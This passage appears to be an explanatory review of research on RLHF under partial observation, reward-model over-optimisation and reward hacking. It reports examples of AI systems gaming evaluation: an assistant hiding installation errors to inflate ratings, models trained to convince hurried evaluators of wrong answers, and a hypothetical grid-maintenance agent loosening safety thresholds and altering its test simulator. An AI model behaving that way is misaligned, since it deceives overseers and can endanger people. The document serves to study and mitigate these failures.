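Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The overestimation error of an episode is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Averaging each error over the episodes that a policy produces gives two numbers for the policy, which they use to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

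- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

Hiding CUDA errors when the installation has an even chance of success is deceptive inflation. Compared with the visible installation, it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. Attempting a visible installation that will probably fail is overjustification. It reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which keeps her adviser well informed but leaves them no time to plan what to do next.

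They prove that if standard RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the optimal policy doesn't look equally good to the evaluator, then the learned policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The proof assumes that the same states always produce the same observations. It starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent return − true return

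The learned policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal policy, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. For example, when CUDA will probably fail, the visible installation has an apparent return 1.9 higher than stopping and a true return 3.5 lower. These differences add up to 5.4, which is exactly the amount of underestimation that the visible installation removes.

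*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of evaluation error, which is apparent return minus true return. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the better policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. With an even chance of installing CUDA, hiding errors lowers true return by 0.5 and raises evaluation error by 1.5.

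Another of Lang and colleagues' examples shows both failures. The assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 to the return but leaves no message in the log, while a failed one subtracts 1 and is visible. The assistant can also switch on a detailed log that proves success, but the evaluator finds this log annoying, so a success then adds only 4. If the installation has an even chance of success, trying it adds 2 on average without the detailed log and 1.5 with it.

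If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy is installed when the log is quiet, the assistant learns to produce detailed logs that she doesn't want, which is overjustification. If she thinks the chance is 90%, the assistant learns to stop after installing Python and gets 90% of the credit for installing NumPy, which it never tried to do. Compared with installing NumPy quietly, this increases overestimation and removes a small underestimation of the successful attempts, so the policy shows both failures.

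The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't mention intentions. Lang and colleagues base it on an existing definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The definition could therefore apply to an assistant that has no concept of a belief but has learned to use a command that earns higher ratings. The theorem doesn't imply that partial observation always causes harm. For example, with an even chance of installing CUDA and an evaluator who is 90% suspicious, standard RLHF selects the best policy.

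### What the feedback leaves open when the belief is known

Suppose the developers know B exactly and fit the reward model with the correct formula. The evaluator's choices then reveal B·G, the expected return of each log, up to a constant. The developers still have to recover G from B·G.

This is sometimes impossible. Suppose two outcomes look the same to the evaluator, and she believes each is equally likely. If her feedback reveals an average return of 2, the two returns could be 2 and 2, 10 and −6, or any other pair that sums to 4. Adding 8 to one return and subtracting 8 from the other doesn't change any of her choices. The kernel of B is the set of all changes to G that leave B·G unchanged.

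Not every change in the kernel is a real possibility, because returns are sums of rewards for the states in an episode, and different episodes can share states. Write Γ for the operation that turns rewards into returns, and im Γ for the set of returns it can produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a candidate G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is in both the kernel of B and im Γ. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback identifies the returns up to a constant, as it would under full observation.

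In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero even though a quiet log could mean Python alone or Python with NumPy. The evaluator can identify three other kinds of episode from the log: doing nothing, trying and failing to install NumPy without Python, and trying and failing to install it after installing Python. The difference in return between the two failed installations is the value of having Python. Adding this to the return for doing nothing gives the return for Python alone. The developers can then work out the return for a silent NumPy installation from the average return for a quiet log, provided the evaluator considers both explanations possible.

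The CUDA example remains ambiguous. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, her choices are consistent with a return of 11 for each, but also with a return of 101 for a success with errors suppressed and −79 for a success with errors visible. A policy trained on the second pair of returns would suppress errors.

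A learner that knows B can therefore do worse than one that ignores it. Suppose the two look-alike outcomes both have a true return of 2, and a third outcome, which the evaluator can recognise, has a return of 3. Standard RLHF assigns returns of 2, 2 and 3 and correctly chooses the third outcome. A learner that takes B into account might infer returns of 10, −6 and 3, which fit the feedback equally well, and choose the first outcome. If the true returns were 10, −6 and 3, standard RLHF would miss the best outcome. The feedback is the same in both cases, so the learner needs some other reason to prefer one set of returns, or a cautious way of acting without one.

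### Experiments with a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested both methods on the installation examples. Their simulated evaluator followed the choice formula exactly, and they trained the reward models on her choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct episodes. They then calculated the best policy for each reward model. Each combination produced the same policy in all ten training runs.

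| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about an ambiguous log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to be a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to be a hidden failure | Installs with errors visible | Stops after the driver (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to be a silent success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (optimal) |
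| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to be a silent success | Installs with a detailed log | Installs quietly (optimal) |

Standard RLHF failed in all four settings. Modelling the evaluator's belief gave the optimal policy in three of them, and Lang and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to ambiguity. When CUDA had a 50% chance of success, the feedback could not determine how the evaluator values a success with suppressed errors, and the reward model learned values that favoured suppressing them. The same ambiguity was present when CUDA had a 10% chance of success, so they consider the good result there to be luck. Only the two NumPy results are therefore evidence that the method works for the reason the theory gives, and both come from one toy problem.

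A separate test of standard RLHF varied the evaluator's belief and the penalties for hiding errors and for detailed logs. In the CUDA example, the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four cases.

### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

Developers would know B only approximately at best. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes only a bounded error in the inferred returns. The bound grows in proportion to the error in B and also depends on how close B is to leaving some ambiguity.

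The NumPy example shows both effects. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 more than Python alone, and the evaluator thinks a quiet log is 50% likely to mean the installation succeeded. The log's expected value is then 2.5 above that of Python alone. If the developers assume her belief is 55%, they infer that NumPy is worth 2.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 4.5. If her belief is actually 5%, the expected value is only 0.25 above Python alone, and developers who assume 10% infer 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5, half the true value. The developers misjudge her belief by five percentage points in both cases, but the second estimate is as sensitive to small errors as the estimate of the drug's effect was when insurance barely varied with wealth.

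### How far real evaluators fit the model

The hardest assumption to meet is that developers know the evaluator's belief. People don't form a probability distribution over every possible history of a computer, and two evaluators may interpret the same log differently. The belief is also hard to learn from feedback. If an evaluator rejects quiet logs, she may suspect hidden failures, or she may like detail. Without further assumptions, developers can't use her choices to separate what she believes from what she wants.

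Lang and colleagues concede that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, but argue that the assumption is optimistic and that practical problems are likely to be at least as bad. This is a reasonable argument that the failures can happen, since they occur even when the evaluator is consistent and calculates expected values correctly. It doesn't show how often they happen, and the thresholds in the examples depend on the exact formula.

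The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's savings and tells her they are growing when they aren't. Such a system controls what the evaluator observes, much as an agent with a picture of an apricot controls what its camera sees. They leave this problem out of their analysis. *RLHS* (2025) points out that their model also leaves out the user's benefit after the interaction ends. Someone who is pleased with a short log today may find next week that the software she needs is missing.

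In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a standard RLHF procedure, then gave human evaluators a limited time, for example 3 to 10 minutes, to judge whether the models' answers were correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, a question-answering test, and by 18.3% on APPS, a set of programming problems.

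Although Wen and colleagues did not set out to train models to mislead, more overestimation without better performance is what deceptive inflation would look like in practice. But their experiment doesn't test the theorem, which compares a policy with the best possible one and needs the evaluator's belief as an input. The cause may also be something other than missing information, because people can misjudge an answer they see in full if they lack the time or skill to check it. Under the theory, one can treat such an answer as partly unobserved, but must then specify what a hurried reader takes in.

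### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole episodes with beliefs about features, such as whether the software works. Each feature has a strength in an episode and a value to the evaluator, which is negative if she dislikes it. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength multiplied by its value. Her rating of a log is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes the features have.

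For example, suppose working software is worth 10 to the evaluator and a concealed error is worth −6. If a short log leads her to believe that each is present with strength 0.5, she rates the episode 2. She would give the same rating if each were worth 2 to her, so the developers can't infer the values from this rating alone. But if another log clearly shows a concealed error and no working software, she rates that episode −6, and the developers can solve for both values from the two ratings. They can then apply these values to episodes that she would misjudge.

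Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity in the returns. This holds if the true feature strengths of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the strengths that the evaluator infers from various observations. So she doesn't need to understand every log, but she has to recognise each kind of problem at least sometimes. If no log ever made her suspect a concealed error, we could not learn from her ratings how much she minds one.

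What the developers know about the evaluator's values can also remove ambiguity. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator views from below. She can see the horizontal positions of the hand and button and whether the hand presses, but not their heights. A reward function that adds 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtracts 1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image therefore has no effect on her ratings. If the developers know that only pressing matters to her and that she doesn't care about the scene's orientation, they can rule out such functions, and her ratings then identify the returns.

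Developers don't have a list of any evaluator's features, so they need a substitute for the true model. Lang and Forré show that a complete model will work if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a capable AI model. Developers would need one version of the model to represent what happened and another to represent what the evaluator thinks happened. For the second, they could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version. They would fit the reward to the evaluator's feedback using the second version, then calculate returns using the first.

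If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, a simpler method may work. Developers would train the reward model on exactly what she saw, and give it the full record only when using it to train the policy. In the RLHF that Lang and colleagues criticise, the reward model instead receives full episodes from the start, so it can learn that she prefers episodes in which errors are suppressed.

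Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and had not tested it. It requires the evaluator's features to correspond to weighted sums of the AI model's internal features, and Wentworth's objection about the ghosts of ancestors applies here too. They consider getting the second version to share her blind spots the most speculative part. An AI model can imitate a person's answers without internal representations that match that person's beliefs.

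Li and colleagues object that such approaches rely on hand-specified belief states, which don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model to look for deception in the full record of what a system did. In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, they report a 26% improvement over the strongest alternative at reducing deception in a role-playing task.

Lang and colleagues suggest two ways to give the evaluator more information instead of modelling what she lacks. She could question the system about the parts she didn't see, but getting reliable answers about what a system knows is an unsolved problem. Developers could also combine many evaluations of partial records with a few evaluations of full ones, which take more work. For the two look-alike outcomes that average 2, a full view of one would be enough to determine both values. If the evaluator's choices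 showed that it was worth 10, the other would have to be worth −6.

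## A learned reward model as a proxy for human judgement

Even if evaluators see everything that matters, a reward model learns from a limited number of their comparisons, so its scores contain errors. When developers train a policy to raise those scores, the true reward usually improves at first. Beyond some point, the scores can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

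### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an answer's true quality and the reward model's error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score is their sum. An answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. A score this high overstates quality on average, but expected quality still rises with the score, reaching 4 at a score of 8.

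Now suppose that for one answer in 100, the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| Proxy score | Expected quality without glitches | Expected quality with glitches | Share of such answers that are glitches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 91% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

Answers with a glitch score 8 quite often, but an answer without one needs an extraordinary combination of quality and luck to score that high. Selecting for higher scores therefore improves quality only up to a score of about 4.

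In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens as the required score rises without limit. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the error is independent of quality, slightly more than heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the selected answers falls back to the average for all answers. If the error has light enough tails, as a normal error does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising for ever. The glitches in the table are normally distributed, so expected quality would eventually rise again, by about 1 point for every 101 points of score.

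Developers usually try to contain reward-model errors by penalising the policy for moving away from the base model, which is the model they started from. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

where P(x) is the new policy's probability of giving answer x and Q(x) is the base model's. Suppose the base model gives an answer that scores 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the base model, raises the average score by 10 at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If another answer scores a million and appears once in a trillion attempts, a policy could give it once in 100,000 attempts. The average score would again rise by 10, but the divergence would be 0.00015. Quality would hardly change, because almost all the answers would be the same as before.

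Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small divergence. They don't show that training would find such a policy. They think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, and that quality might grow too. An upper limit on the reward would prevent the problem.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring texts found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, though both date from 2024 or earlier. The theorems that guarantee good results when tails are light also require the error to be independent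 of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It covers at least two problems. In the selection form, choosing cases with high readings selects for large measurement errors as well as high values of the hidden quantity. In the causal form, someone changes the reading by some means other than changing the hidden quantity.

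In the thermometer example, someone who picks a room because its thermometer reads 25 still gets a warmer room than usual, but using a match to produce that reading does not warm the room.

The length of an answer is a similar proxy for its quality. If thorough answers tend to be longer, picking the longest of ten existing answers gives a better one on average than picking one at random. But telling the model to pad its answers makes them longer without making them better, much as encainide suppressed premature heartbeats without saving lives.

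Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the base model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Because it only selects among the base model's answers, it doesn't change how score relates to quality among them, so quality can fall only if the highest-scoring answers were already worse than those with lower scores. Reinforcement learning can also make a policy produce answers that the base model almost never gave, and the reward model's training data may contain nothing like them.

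### Over-optimisation in experiments

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are useless and score 0. Another 9% are good, with a true value of 1 and a score of 1. The remaining 1% are also useless, but the reward model wrongly gives them a score of 2. With best-of-n sampling, the average true value is 0.09 for one answer, 0.56 for the best of 10 and 0.71 for the best of 25. It then falls to 0.37 for the best of 100 and 0.01 for the best of 500, because a large enough sample nearly always contains a useless answer that scores 2. If the reward model made this mistake on only 0.1% of answers, and 9.9% were good, the average true value would peak at 0.95 for the best of about 45.

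Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of curve in 2022, in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators, which let them calculate the true reward of any policy. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies. As a policy's KL divergence from the base model grew, its gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of that divergence, then declined. More preference data changed the curve, but they found no simple rule for how.

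Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. Let M be the number of comparisons in the training data and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. The achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers. Only a fraction p of these are relevant to any given prompt, and the comparisons give no information about other answers. So no method can do better than picking the best of about 2pM answers. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average gain from picking the best of N answers is at most σ√(2 log N). By a separate argument, the gain is also at most σ√(2K), regardless of the data.

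The formula limits the gain to 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 relevant comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. It also suggests that, with 1,000 relevant comparisons, the policy should move no further than a KL divergence of about 7.6, because moving further cannot raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged them into 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It held for different proxy sizes, noisy labels and two optimisation methods.

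This is good evidence about how fast gains level off when the gold model is the standard. The formula does not predict a decline because it gives the best result achievable with the data, and a real policy can do worse. Experiments with a gold model also cannot reveal errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. If both score confident answers above correct ones, the measured true reward will rise as the answers get worse.

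Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons, deteriorates in a similar way at high KL divergence.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* credits a study of best-of-n and related methods with showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which appears to draw on the same study, by Khalaf and colleagues, lists other possibilities, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. As a counterexample to a universal rule, it describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks answers correctly,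 so best-of-n never makes them worse. The outcome therefore depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects, and the average size of the errors is a poor guide to that.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking for proxies that are imperfect but correlate with the true reward in ordinary use. Their definition starts from a reference policy, such as the base model or the way people already do a job. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under this policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

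Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst that can happen for a given correlation. Standardise both rewards so that under the reference policy they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then

true reward = r × proxy reward + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z, also standardised, is the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of p, the first term contributes rp. Nobody knows the new policy's average Z, but it can't be arbitrarily low unless the policy's behaviour has changed a lot.

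The measure of change here is the chi-squared divergence D. For each action in each situation, divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the reference policy. D is the variance of this ratio under the reference policy. Raising the proxy reward by p requires a D of at least p². In the worst case, the rest of the change, D − p², has all gone towards lowering Z, which can reduce its average by up to √(D − p²). The worst-case gain in true reward is therefore

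rp − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and p is 1. If D is 1.25, the worst-case gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If D is 5, it is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. The proxy and the improvement in proxy reward are the same in both cases, but only the first policy is guaranteed to be better than the reference policy. The worst-case gain falls to zero when D is about 2.8.

Chi-squared divergence increases much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes a rare action common. The two policies that exploited heavy-tailed scores had KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015, but both had chi-squared divergences of about 100. But the bound doesn't apply to a policy that takes actions the reference policy never takes, because a correlation under the reference policy carries no information about those actions.

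Some training methods, such as success conditioning, keep D low automatically. Developers collect a policy's attempts at a task and train the policy to imitate the successful ones. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that the exact version of this method improves the success rate in proportion to how far the policy moves in chi-squared divergence. In a single-step task, the method scales each action's frequency in proportion to that action's success rate. If we treat the success rate as the proxy reward, D equals p², so the true gain is exactly rp and any positive correlation guarantees an improvement.

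That safety can make progress very slow. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round of training raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Developers can speed up training by counting only attempts above some score as successes, but Russo warns that this risks optimising something other than the true objective.

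### Training for the worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues' own remedy, called ORPO, maximises proxy reward minus a penalty for chi-squared divergence. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the worst-case formula directly and call this max-min training. They compared the two methods in five simulated tasks, each with a known flaw in the proxy:

- In the traffic task, the proxy counts the speed of vehicles where the true reward counts commuting time.
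- In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out political costs.
- In the glucose task, the proxy measures a patient's expected costs instead of blood sugar.
- In the tomato task, the proxy gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler as well as for watering plants.
- In the language task, a model with 70 million parameters stands in for one with 8 billion.

In the table, the reference policy scores 0 on true reward.

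| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In the pandemic task, max-min training improved on the reference policy, while ORPO did worse than it, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. Max-min training also had a better worst case than ORPO in every task. But it earned less true reward than ORPO in three of the five tasks, and its worst case was negative in all five. The formula therefore did not guarantee an improvement in any task, even though the policies improved on the reference under the particular true rewards that Liu and colleagues used. These worst cases also leave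 out situations that the reference policy never encountered.

Max-min training needs a value for r, which developers can't measure without knowing the true reward. A poor choice can produce a policy worse than the reference policy. In the tomato task, the reference policy's true reward was 5.96 before standardisation. Max-min training reached 8.24 with r set to 0.4, but only 0.16 with r set to 0.7.

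### Making the score respond to quality

Limiting how far a policy moves does not correct the errors in the reward model. Causal reward models are designed to reduce those errors by making the score respond to what makes an answer good rather than to features that merely accompany good answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an example of this problem from Wahi (2026), in which a mutated prompt raised a system's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had mimicked the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

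A reward model can learn to reward length even when its evaluators judge quality perfectly. Suppose evaluators rate answers by their true quality, which has a variance of 1. The reward model can't observe quality directly, so it predicts it from a reading of the content and from length, which is informative because thorough answers run longer. With length suitably scaled, each measurement equals quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1. The best prediction of quality is then one third of the content reading plus one third of the length. This formula is right for ordinary answers, but a policy that pads an answer by 3 units of length raises its score by 1 point without improving it.

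One remedy is to intervene on length in the training data. Developers copy each answer, lengthen or shorten the copies by random amounts without changing the content, and give them the original's rating. Length then predicts quality less well, while the content reading predicts it as well as before. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 3 and the reward model trains on the edited copies, the best prediction gives length a weight of only 0.05. Developers can go further by training on pairs that differ only in length and labelling every pair a tie, which pushes the weight towards zero.

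| Training data | Weight on content reading | Weight on length | Average squared error on ordinary answers | Score gained by padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Answers with random changes in length | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Length has no influence | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The causal versions predict ordinary ratings less accurately, because length is informative about answers that nobody has padded. A developer who compared the three versions on ordinary answers would choose the one that is easiest to exploit. The causal versions look better only in a test that includes padded answers.

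The method makes two causal assumptions that developers can't confirm from the existing ratings. The first is that the edits change only length. If trimming removes a necessary step from a proof, the edited answer no longer deserves the original's rating, and the reward model learns to ignore missing steps. The second is that length itself doesn't matter to people. Someone who wants a quick reply is worse off with a padded one, so a reward model that ignores length doesn't capture her preference. Developers could check both assumptions by asking people to rate a sample of the edited answers, though this requires collecting more ratings.

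The developers must also know which features to edit. Suppose a confident tone is a third clue, as informative as content or length. A reward model trained on ordinary answers then gives each clue a weight of one quarter. If the developers remove the influence of length, the weights on content and tone both rise to one third. Padding an answer no longer raises its score, but a confident tone raises it more than before.

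Liu and colleagues' experiments also show that a guarantee can depend on which features are listed. One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the worst case could involve only the proxy's features, this version guaranteed improvements of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case using the true reward's features, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

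Without a list of features, developers can look for signs that a score is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward wherever several models disagree about an action's value or annotators disagree about its rating. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests with simulated annotators. But the method assumes that errors are larger where disagreement is larger. Reward models trained on the same ordinary answers would all learn to associate length with quality, so they would agree on too high a score for a padded answer.

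Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble of reward models in the language task. Before standardisation, it raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min training and 16.51 for ORPO. They suggest combining better reward models with limits on the policy, which makes sense because the two address different weaknesses.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how hard a system optimised it. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as showing that any non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

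Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is the share of days on which it cleans the kitchen plus the share on which it cleans the bathroom. The proxy reward is the same but weights the bathroom share by 0.9. A robot that cleans the kitchen on 50% of days and the bathroom on 60% has a true reward of 1.10 and a proxy reward of 1.04. If those shares change to 60% and 49%, its proxy reward rises to 1.041 but its true reward falls to 1.09. Any other error in the weights would allow a similar trade, because a policy can shift effort between rooms by arbitrarily small amounts.

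A proxy is "hackable" if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Training may not make that change, and the loss may be small if it does. The robot loses only 0.01, and if it can clean both rooms every day, that policy is best under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues rule out a general guarantee for a proxy that is merely close to the true reward.

### How much a designer would have to specify

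*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the loss can be very large for a sufficiently capable agent. A consequentialist objective, in the paper's sense, scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, unlike objectives that score the actions themselves, such as imitating a person.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list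 in advance.

Their definition of catastrophe compares two agents that know nothing about human preferences. The first also knows nothing about the world, so it is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second knows exactly how the world works but maximises an arbitrary reward, so it rearranges the world into something people would almost certainly hate. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values these two agents achieve.

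The main theorem gives the minimum information about human preferences, in bits, that a proxy must contain to keep a fully optimising agent above the threshold. This minimum is the product of a number that grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome and the reciprocal of the chance that the agent can bring about a particular outcome. If the agent can't bring about most outcomes, the designer has to specify many safe ones as backups.

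Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent with the arbitrary reward achieves about 0.001, including the theorem's allowance for variation. The first number is then about 4 bits. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about any particular outcome, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset has 300,000.

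The number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes only about 10 bits. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger totals because fully describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a blackout the next day. People and reward models generalise much better than this. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with identical rewards. They argue that this need not help, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar outcomes probably are too. Their argument depends heavily on how strongly the outcomes in a group tend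 to be in or out of reach together. Take a group of a billion outcomes, each within reach with a probability of one in a billion. If they all come within reach together, the designer still needs about a billion groups in the plan. If each comes within reach independently, at least one will be within reach 63% of the time, and the designer needs only about 1.6 groups.

Another condition is that the agent optimises the proxy completely. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information about preferences, some combination of proxy and optimisation limit does better than the harmless ignorant policy, as long as such policies differ in value. They call this Goldilocks' law. It fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but a developer can't use it to work out where to set the limit.

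Marklund and colleagues say in their abstract that the results apply to any objective from modern AI development pipelines. Their conclusion is more cautious, because developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it would behave as if it were.

The designer in the theorem also has to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In practice, an agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and people could correct the reward as they saw what the agent did. The grid's operators could then judge looser safety thresholds when the agent first proposed them, without having to anticipate the idea. This would work only if the agent's reports let them see what it was proposing.
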